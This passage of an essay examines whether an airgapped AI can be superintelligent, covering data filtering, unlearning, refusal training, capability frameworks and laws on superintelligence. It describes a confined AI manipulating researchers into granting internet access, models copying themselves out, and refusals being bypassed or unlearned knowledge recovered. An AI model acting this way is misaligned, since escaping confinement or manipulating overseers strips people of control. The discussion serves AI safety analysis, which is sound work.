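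One more way to defend the contradiction argument is to define intelligence as power. A sealed machine has very little power, so by that definition it can't be superintelligent, whether or not its box has a flaw.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving a definition of this type when someone asked him what intelligence was. He called it the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded the point and added that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Rulers are powerful mainly because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Patel also gives the opposite example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the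 high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

Patel's examples count against a definition of intelligence that measures what people can achieve from the position they hold. They are a weaker objection to Legg and Hutter's version, which averages over many environments, since Stalin would not be in charge of the Soviet Union in most of them. Even so, the examples help explain why confinement shouldn't affect whether an AI is called superintelligent. An American president loses command of the armed forces at noon on the last day of the term, and nobody thinks the president becomes less intelligent at that moment. Likewise, a machine can lose its power to act when somebody unplugs its network cable and still be as intelligent as before.

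One reply to Patel is that his examples show only that power also depends on other things, such as charisma, ambition and a taste for risk. The best player in a professional basketball league is seldom the tallest, but height still matters, since hardly anyone short gets into the league. Similarly, intelligence can greatly help people gain power even if rulers aren't geniuses.

Another reply is that groups can have power that their members lack. Patel himself says that a country with many inventive people can become powerful even if the inventors don't, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else rather than a single AI to outthink them. A reader who answered Patel's essay on the EA Forum adds that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI might cooperate in pursuing their goals, and that one system might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel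 for people. Confinement weakens this reply a good deal. Ten thousand copies in the sealed room could divide up a problem and think about it very well, but if they shared one lamp, they could still send out only one yes or no at a time.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that power is a more useful concept than intelligence. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. A sealed room is a clear example of such a limit. The machine might rewrite its program many times and still have only a lamp, although it would presumably choose its answers better.

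They also say that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", partly because they think human ability comes from tools rather than biology. A Stone Age person with a modern brain couldn't forecast an election, and people keep getting better at such tasks as their tools, including AI, improve. If the person reading the machine's screen may count the machine as a tool, then the two together can do whatever the machine can, and no machine can ever surpass people in this sense. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, no system with a helpful user can be superintelligent, whether or not it is confined.

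Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a confined AI is less likely to escape by persuading its human reader than Chalmers supposes. But the prediction is narrow, because a reader who acts on a machine's advice usually believes that doing so is in everyone's interest.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, make intelligence depend on an agent's surroundings without equating it with power. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that an agent's performance will generally change if its context does. They conclude that intelligence belongs to an "agent-in-context", which may include other agents, language and technology. On this view, the machine with a laboratory and the machine with a lamp are two systems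 that differ in intelligence, and it is a mistake to ask how intelligent the machine is by itself.

However, an agent can keep a disposition of its own while its performance varies with context, as the vase stays fragile in its bubble wrap. Barack and Jaegle's view also fails to give the sceptic a contradiction. It implies that the machine together with its sealed room is not superintelligent but that the same machine together with a laboratory is, and opening a door could turn the first system into the second.

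## What if the limit is built into the system itself?

Letting the machine out of the sealed room restores everything it could do before, because the room never changed the machine. Other limits are part of the system itself, and opening the door would not remove them. Consider four people who will not remove a patient's appendix this afternoon: a surgeon locked in a cellar, a baker, a surgeon who retired thirty years ago, and a surgeon who thinks the patient doesn't need the operation. The first surgeon could operate if someone unlocked the cellar, but the baker would still lack the skill.

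Engineers can build comparable limits into an AI. They can leave knowledge out of its training data, remove the knowledge afterwards, train the system to refuse, or design it to work in a single field or to have no goals. An ability may then be absent, weakened or unused, and an examiner who sees only a score of zero can't tell which.

### The effort needed to bring an ability back

One way to find out is to measure how much effort it takes to restore the ability. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described a similar test of his own memory. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and timed how long he took to relearn them. If a list took 1,000 seconds the first time and 600 the second, he had saved 40% of the time, so some of the list must have stayed in his memory.

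The same sum works for an AI:

saving = 1 − (effort to restore the ability ÷ effort to teach it to a similar system that never had it)

If the saving in effort is close to 100%, the system already had the ability but wasn't using it. If it is close to zero, the ability was absent. A figure in between suggests the ability was weakened. Effort can mean examples, computing time or money.

The comparison with a similar system is essential for a superintelligence, which would presumably learn everything fast. If it learned Portuguese in an afternoon, this would not show that it had already known the language, since a similar system that had never seen Portuguese might also need only an afternoon. The test also depends on the skill of whoever runs it. An ability that a hundred attempts fail to restore may return on the next, so a low saving is always provisional.

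### Leaving knowledge out

A language model learns from text, so engineers can try to keep it ignorant of a subject by deleting the relevant text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in one version a second program checked some of these before deletion. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a later stage.

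Always picking the longest of the four answers would have earned a score of 46% on the original exam, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models given the best available treatments after training, which is strong evidence that the knowledge was absent. But the attempt was small, using only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the main difficulty to be getting good teaching material.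 The harmless stand-in texts and their exam cost over $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They deleted single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, since a history of a war may contain one paragraph about typhus. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

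*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their training data, but that it is hard to label so much text accurately. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency can come from almost any text. If so, a laboratory could keep knowledge of a particular virus out of a system, but would struggle to keep out lying, which is common in fiction.

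A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer, and the models did well. They suggest that a company could connect such a model to a database of sensitive material only when it works for trusted users. The limit would then depend on controlling access to the database. A company might also undo the limit by accident, since, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns, a model trained without a dangerous ability may acquire it through online search.

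A superintelligence might also work out the missing knowledge for itself. Bostrom suspected that a system with only facts about peptides might do this. The experiments so far provide little evidence either way. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained only on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It occasionally produced phrases close to the idea of a moving Earth, but never a coherent case for one. With 110 million parameters, it could barely sustain an explanation over several sentences, so its failure is no guide to what a superintelligence could do. A system that knew physics thoroughly could probably reconstruct a good deal of engineering, but not the results of clinical trials.

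### Removing it afterwards

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. One common method trains the model until its internal activity on the unwanted subject resembles random noise, while its activity on everything else stays roughly the same. Researchers have often recovered unlearned knowledge with little effort.

At the largest size Rathi and Radford tested, the unlearned model needed about 92% less medical text (one-thirteenth as much) to catch up with an ordinary model than a model that had never seen the medical tokens. The unlearned model still had most of its knowledge, even though it had looked much more ignorant at the start.

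Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a similar mismatch between how ignorant a model looks and how ignorant it is. They trained most of their models on educational web pages with the most medical 20% of the text removed. They applied unlearning to one version after training. On another they used what they call suppression, in which every 50 training steps they pushed the model away from correctly predicting some of the deleted medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical articles as well as a model trained on everything. These are the results at about one billion parameters.

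| Treatment | Extra error on medical questions beforehand | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | 1.27 | 100,000 |
| Deleting single tokens | 3.04 | 230,000 |
| Deleting documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 150,000 |
| Deleting documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2,090,000 |

The extra error measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probability a model gave to the right answers than the model trained on everything did. The unlearned model had the largest extra error of the four. It caught up after 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of one long novel, while the suppressed model needed nearly 14 times as many.

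Even two million tokens is tiny beside the roughly 20 billion in the original training, and far below the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Much of the difference in results probably comes from how each study measured learning. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles, which helps it predict them, without learning the facts needed to answer exam questions.

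Nobody has run these experiments on anything close to a superintelligence, and the trends with model size conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining in proportion to their original training, which suggests that a very large model would be harder to limit. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew from 3 times at the smallest model size to 20 times at the largest.

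### Training it to refuse

A model trained to refuse questions about poisons still has the information needed to answer them. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that later training typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities without changing them. People have repeatedly got past refusals, and have sometimes weakened a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for an unrelated purpose. The saving is therefore usually close to 100%, and the ability is unused.

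So refusal training doesn't stop a system from being a superintelligence, any more than scruples stop someone from being a chemist. Harding and Sharadin were inclined to say that a model which never attempts a task has lost the ability. The restoration test gives a more useful answer because it measures how much ability a model has lost by what it would take to restore it, from a nudge to years of retraining.

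Engineers can also leave a subject out of a model's training and then teach the model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens declined them twice as often as the ordinary one, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. The researchers think this is because it only had to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar.

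### An intellect without goals

Bengio and colleagues would build an intelligent AI without goals, rather than remove knowledge from it. Their proposed Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data and weighs them by how well they fit and how simple they are. The other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. A doctor might ask how likely it is that a patient's fever comes from malaria, given the blood count and a recent trip to Ghana, and get the answer 0.3.

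In training, each question has a single correct output, the probability that follows from the theories. An ideal Scientist AI would therefore have no freedom to choose a number for its effect on the doctor. A real one would only approximate the ideal, though Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring it closer. They also propose that it make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist. Otherwise it might favour an election forecast that would come true only because voters had read it.

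If such a system's probabilities were far better than the experts' in nearly every subject, it would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Its answers are only numbers, but a general could ask it to rate a thousand battle plans and then choose the highest-rated one. It would fail OpenAI's definition of AGI because it isn't autonomous, and Russell's definition hardly applies to a system with no objectives. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards agents that pursue rewards, which the Scientist AI doesn't do, but a short program could ask it at every step which action would probably earn the most reward, and then take that action. The program would do none of the thinking, so any rewards it earned would be due to the Scientist AI's predictions.

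That short program is also the basis of the main objection to the design. Anyone who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach a goal, and carries out the answers, has made an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could do this on purpose or by accident, and that feeding in new observations could make the combined system aware of its situation. The Scientist AI has no goals, but it can work out how to achieve a given goal, and a user can use that ability without retraining the system.

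Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guard. It would estimate the probability that a question or answer leads to harm, and withhold the answer if that probability was too high. Somebody with their own copy could leave out the guard, and they say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. The design would still be better than a superintelligence with aims of its own, because somebody would have to supply the harmful goal.

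### A superintelligence for medicine

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to limit the range of a system as well as its independence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that always serve people, "tend towards the domain specific" and are not highly autonomous. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

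Suleyman's main example is a "medical superintelligence". Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whereas human doctors solved about 20% at most. A system that did this across all of medicine would be extraordinary, but Bostrom's definition would exclude it because, like a chess program, it would excel in only one field. Bostrom does allow the word with a qualifier, so an "engineering superintelligence" is a system that far outperforms the best human minds at engineering. In that sense, a system could be a "medical superintelligence" without being a "superintelligence".

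By Suleyman's own description, a humanist superintelligence is not a superintelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he described superintelligence on a podcast as a system that can improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently of human control, and he called this "the anti-goal".

Suleyman's essay does not explain how engineers would keep each system within its field. They might train it only on medicine, so that it would have no ability at law. Or they might take a general system and instruct it to discuss only medicine, in which case the medical product could still be a general superintelligence. The two products might look identical to a patient, and the only way to tell them apart would be to try to restore the other abilities. Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them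 learn, organise their lives and feel supported, and it is hard to see how such a companion could be narrow.

### How many fields can go missing?

Superhuman skill in one field clearly isn't enough to make a system superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the Go program AlphaGo. Fletcher and Khan note that search engines and spreadsheets have long beaten people at single tasks without anyone calling them AGI.

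At the other extreme, suppose examiners divide human knowledge into fifty fields and a machine greatly outperforms people in 49 of them. Most people would call 49 of 50 "virtually all", but hardly anyone would say that of 25. No exact number in between marks where the description stops applying, just as no exact number of lost hairs makes a man bald.

Fields are hard to count. Medicine might be one field, or it might be forty specialties. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any way of dividing up and weighting tasks is arbitrary, so intelligence can't be reduced to one scale. Fields also overlap. The models that Glarou and Jaggi kept from learning medicine got somewhat worse at biology, and a system with no chemistry would presumably be poor at medicine, cookery and much of engineering. Some abilities matter in almost every field.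 Bengio and colleagues mention limiting how far ahead an AI can plan as one way to make it safer. A system could lose more fields to that limit than to the deletion of a dozen subjects, since it would affect architecture, warfare, research and chess.

Making odd mistakes is different from missing a whole field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things but unable to do others that people find easy. An image classifier, for example, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions and still have general intelligence, so such errors don't prove, as critics claim, that the system isn't intelligent.

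Their argument is a better defence of the claim that a system is highly intelligent than of the claim that it is superintelligent. They think that AI will probably keep some weaknesses where people do better, and they would drop the ranking from narrow AI to superintelligence. But a system can make odd mistakes in a field and still outperform people in it. A machine that mistakes a coat button for a tumour once in 10,000 scans can still read X-rays better than any radiologist. A system could therefore make many strange errors and still meet Bostrom's definition, as long as it fell short of people in only a few fields.

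Removing a field of knowledge from a system may not remove its intelligence about that field either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and add that success need not come on the first try. If a system with no medical knowledge could read the textbooks on Monday and outperform every doctor by Friday, then on their definition it is already highly intelligent about medicine, and filtering out that knowledge only delays its performance by a few days.

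## What does confinement show about safety, and how do rules and laws count it?

When engineers keep medicine out of a system's training data, they change the system itself, so the gap in its knowledge remains when somebody moves it, whereas a sealed room no longer confines a system that has been moved out. A laboratory that mentions confinement to reassure the public therefore has to be careful about whether it is claiming that confinement makes its machine safe or that confinement means the machine is not superintelligent.

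Suppose a warehouse stores chlorine in a steel cylinder. The gas is no danger to the staff while the valve is shut, so the manager can fairly call it safe. But a label saying the gas was not poisonous because the cylinder was sealed would mislead the lorry driver, the next owner and the fire brigade.

The claim that a confined AI is safe describes the machine and its room together, and it may well be true. The claim that the AI is not superintelligent presents a fact about the room as a fact about the machine. Under Bostrom's definition, this second claim is false even while the machine is confined. Under a definition based on present power, it is true until a technician connects a cable, and then it becomes false although the machine itself has not changed. People who hear "safe because it is confined" know to check later whether the machine is still confined, but "not superintelligent"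 gives them no reason to check because it leaves out the room. An insurer might rely on that phrase alone to set a three-year premium.

A system is not safe just because it is not superintelligent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that a system's effects depend on what it can do, the actions it may take, the people who use it and the safeguards around it. They add that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if companies deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. For example, a mediocre program that runs a hospital's drug pumps may be more dangerous than a highly intelligent system with no output.

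### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The most useful vocabulary for the safety claim comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The paper divides a system's capabilities according to its affordances.

Suppose a laboratory keeps a very capable model on an airgapped computer in its basement, with one terminal that four researchers use. Before the laboratory sealed the basement, tests showed that the model could prove new theorems, browse the web and break into a badly defended computer network.

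The AI's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible affordances, including ones it doesn't have. They include all three of those skills, even when the basement is sealed.

The confined AI's contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. It can print text for four people, so it can give them a proof, some advice or a flattering remark. It can't browse the web.

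The confined AI's reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from inside its confinement. If it could persuade one of the four researchers to connect a cable, web browsing would be one of its reachable capabilities.

| Task | Absolute | Contextual | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem for a researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
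| Browse the web | Yes | No | If it can get a researcher to connect it |
| Break into a company's network | Yes | No | If it can get a researcher to connect it |

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate a large gap with a trained system that is in storage and isn't running. It has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot but neither of the other two kinds. The silent machine is similar, except that it can still think.

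Their example of a reachable capability is addition. A model such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it can find a calculator. Absolute capabilities are also a poor measure of intellect, because with "any hypothetical set of available affordances" an unintelligent chatbot could get answers from a highly intelligent one.

Sharkey and colleagues also count a model's standing instructions, and any database it consults, as part of the system. If a researcher carries a hacking manual into the basement on a memory stick and adds it to those instructions, the system's absolute capabilities may grow, even though the model is the same. A laboratory can therefore make an isolated system more dangerous through what it sends in. Sharkey and colleagues want a new audit whenever the database changes, so a sealed machine that received the latest scientific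 journals every month would need an audit every month.

Training can widen the gap between a model's absolute capabilities and its contextual and reachable ones, and someone who watched only the model's behavior would not notice. While the model learns from a fixed collection of text, it can do almost nothing except predict the next word, so its contextual and reachable capabilities barely change. Its absolute capabilities may increase enormously in that time.

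A system's reachable capabilities depend on its skill as well as its surroundings. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a single terminal. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access. So the fact that a form of confinement held last year's model for twelve months is only weak evidence that it will hold this year's.

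### What a safety claim from confinement has to show

Calling a system safe because it is confined means claiming that none of its reachable capabilities is seriously harmful and that nobody will do serious harm with its outputs. A laboratory that makes this claim has to show that the isolation is as described, that it will last, and that people will use the outputs safely.

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that tests they had believed to be isolated were connected to the internet. A floor plan or a line in the test instructions is therefore poor evidence of isolation. Someone, preferably not the person who designed the room, has to trace the cables and try to get a signal out. Sharkey and colleagues assign part of this work to security audits, which would check that a system has no more connections than its developers intended.

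Isolation that holds today may fail next month. Suppose that on any given day there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody breaks the isolation, by accident or on purpose. The chance that it fails at some point within a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

If the laboratory cuts the daily risk to one in 10,000, the chance over a year falls to about 3.6%, but over ten years it rises back to about 31%. These figures assume that every day is equally risky and independent of the others. The real risk might be higher, since staff get careless with a machine that has never caused trouble, and the machine may be learning how they think.

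The isolation also has to hold for every copy. A stolen copy of the model has the same absolute capabilities as the confined original, and the thief can give it any affordances they like. Sharkey and colleagues recommend keeping track of every copy of a highly capable model. They point out that the most capable systems are the most attractive to thieves and the most likely to be able to copy themselves out. The risk of unintended affordances therefore rises with a system's abilities, so more capable systems need stronger confinement.

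Most confinement will probably erode through sensible requests. Researchers ask for a second terminal, then a printer, then a connection to the laboratory's internal library. Each change makes the machine more useful, and none looks alarming on its own. One of Sharkey and colleagues' main recommendations fits this problem well. They would require an audit of any proposed change to a system's affordances before it is made. They would also widen access in stages, with trusted evaluators ahead of the public.

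Finally, the claim has to cover what people do with the outputs. Sharkey and colleagues count monitors "and the people looking at them" among a system's physical interfaces. If one of the four researchers copies a program from the screen and runs it on an online laptop, the program has access to the internet even though the machine is still in the basement and its airgap is intact. Confinement also doesn't stop a reader with bad intentions from asking for a poison recipe and getting it, even from a machine that has no aims of its own.

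### How laboratories and testers rate a restricted system

Leading AI companies already separate a system's abilities from the measures that restrain it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability levels in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Evaluators determine which level a model has reached by testing a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI then decides separately whether its safeguards are good enough for a model at that level. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* works similarly. It pairs each capability threshold with required safeguards, and evaluators test models without the safety training that could hide what they can do.

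Under either document, a laboratory can't lower a model's rating by confining it, because confinement counts as a safeguard. Confinement may make the model acceptable to use, but if the rating is high and the safeguard is poor, someone has to fix it. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for models at its highest level, "Critical". Companies write these rules for themselves and can rewrite them, and the rules cover a few dangerous abilities rather than superintelligence as a whole.

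Outside testers can also rate abilities with the restraints removed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has them try to break into simulated company networks. With a model's safeguards off, such a test can show an ability that refusals would have hidden. But if nobody is defending the network, the result doesn't show how well the model would do against active defenders.

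A simulated network lets a model use an ability without giving it access to a real company's network. Such a test is itself a kind of confinement, and it is the best way so far to measure what a confined system could do elsewhere. It works only if the simulation is realistic and the model is fully isolated. *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Armstrong Teasdale, reports that a June 2026 order directs three US cabinet secretaries to create a similar, classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.

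The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, lists capabilities and affordances separately among the sources of large-scale risk. The affordances include a model's access to tools and the degree of human oversight. Removing a model's internet connection would therefore improve the assessment of its affordances but not of its capabilities. The code also expects companies to test a model with tools like those it will have once it is in use.

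This is close to Sharkey and colleagues' view that auditors should examine a system more closely as either its absolute capabilities or its affordances increase. But the AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market. A laboratory that used a confined model only for internal work could stay largely outside the rules, however capable the model was. Confinement wouldn't change the model's rating under the code, but it might mean that nobody outside the laboratory ever asked for a rating.

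### A bill that counts what a system could easily become

American legislators have tried to define superintelligence in law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress in September of that year. Its definition of artificial superintelligence covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of these characteristics:

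1. It can enable a device or software to work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and with broad objectives.
2. It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can give a device or software the potential to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

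The bill's standard is lower than Bostrom's in that a system need only match people in most domains, rather than greatly exceed them in virtually all. It is higher in that the system must also be able to alter itself, so a machine that outclassed every scientist alive but lacked this ability would not count as a superintelligence.

The phrase "can easily be modified" handles many built-in limits well. A model that only refuses dangerous requests is easy to modify, so refusal training would not exempt it. A model that had never learned chemistry, biology or engineering might be exempt if restoring them took months of retraining. The word "easily" works roughly like the test that compares the effort of restoring an ability with the effort of teaching it from scratch, though the senators set no numerical threshold.

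The word "modified" fits an airgapped system less well, because connecting a cable changes the AI's surroundings and not the AI itself. A company could argue that its sealed machine doesn't work in open-ended environments, and that a perfectly confined machine might rewrite itself without plausibly circumventing anyone's control. On that argument, tighter confinement would make a machine less superintelligent. A court would probably reject it, since the repeated phrase "can enable a device or software" reads like a description of ability. The senators could remove the doubt by writing "modified or connected".

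This definition of superintelligence has very little effect on developers, though. The bill's duties fall on companies that develop "advanced" systems for commerce, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That many operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion a second. The developers would have to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The minimum fine is $1 million a day. The definition matters only to the programme, which would advise Congress on whether superintelligent systems were likely to arise and what to do about them, including possible nationalisation.

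Counting operations is useful for confined systems because inspectors can calculate the total from training records, even if the machine has no output and nobody has tested it. But like the proposed limits on perplexity, the count measures ability only indirectly, and a more efficient training method gets more ability out of the same number of operations.

The bill forbids a developer that hasn't taken part in the programme to "deploy" an advanced system, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. That ban would not apply to a model that stays in the basement, but the duty to take part normally would. The company would therefore gain little by unplugging the model, and much more by training it with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

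The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on the legislation-tracking blog Chemical Facility Security News. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sits on that committee, had just joined as a cosponsor, but according to the post, opposition from the AI industry might stop the bill.

### A proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much stricter law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reuses the phrase "can easily be modified" and applies it to AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. It leaves out Hawley and Blumenthal's requirements on autonomy and self-modification. The definition would also cover a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

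An airgapped system can plan a coup but can't carry one out, so whether it meets the condition about disempowerment depends on whether "capabilities" means absolute or contextual ones. This hardly matters, because either condition is enough and the one about cognitive performance doesn't mention action. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted slightly different wording on 23 September 2026, which covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" and has no phrase about modification. Under that version, a company might try to argue that a model with easily reversible limits doesn't count. A sealed machine with no such limits is a superintelligence under both versions.

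The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban developing superintelligence as well as deploying it, so keeping a system confined would be no defence. It would also create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Congress with a Republican majority.

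If the bill passed, a laboratory would have no reason to confine a system to get around the law, but it might have a reason not to test one. If a company suspected that its confined system was better than people in most fields, testing it would mean collecting evidence against itself. The bill seems designed to address some of this, since its agency would monitor leading systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on companies' reports. The summary's phrase "a broad range of domains" could also cover some of the models that companies were already selling in 2026, depending on how broad a range the agency had in mind.

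### The public statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a petition rather than a law. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in October 2025, and the petition's page showed more than 71,000 signatures. According to the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably".

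The prohibition itself doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes it as something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An airgapped system that could do this would clearly be included, because the description is about cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit development, so building such a system would already be what they want forbidden, even if the laboratory then confined it.

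Confinement could still matter to the conditions for lifting the prohibition. A company might argue that it can develop a superintelligence "safely and controllably" in a sealed room. It would then have to convince scientists in general that the isolation was real, would last and covered the people reading the screen. The argument belongs here more than in the definition of superintelligence, because the company would be offering confinement as evidence of safety that others could examine, and could not use it to exempt its system from the rule.

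### An order that makes everything superintelligent

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives set by people.

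A program that sorts junk mail meets this definition, and so does any airgapped system with a screen. The silent machine is a harder case because it influences nothing outside its room. It might still qualify if "can" again means "could, given the chance", or if a simulation running inside the machine counts as a virtual environment. The order's definition may therefore leave out the silent machine, even though it is the most intelligent of the report's examples.

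A company gains or loses nothing directly either way. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. But the term "Super Intelligence" is confusing. If an agency announced that it kept its "Super Intelligence" systems off the internet, readers could not tell whether it meant a machine that outthinks the human race or a program that sorts benefit claims. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI".

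Researchers in this field have chosen names for their effect before. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recalls that John McCarthy picked "artificial intelligence" in 1955 largely to set a research proposal apart from cybernetics, then the rival approach. Sinha argues that such words distort how people understand the technology and derail law and policy. The argument is plausible here, because a prohibition on "superintelligence" and an order promoting "Super Intelligence" would apply to almost entirely different sets of machines.

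The order could have more effect later. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. The White House need not publish the proposal, and only Congress could enact it. The definition has to reflect the capabilities that the order attributes to today's leading systems, and the order describes those partly by what people gain from them, such as amplified "human ingenuity". If the drafters took that literally, a machine that helps people through a screen could count as a Super Intelligence, but it would stop counting if the screen were switched off, because it would no longer help anyone.
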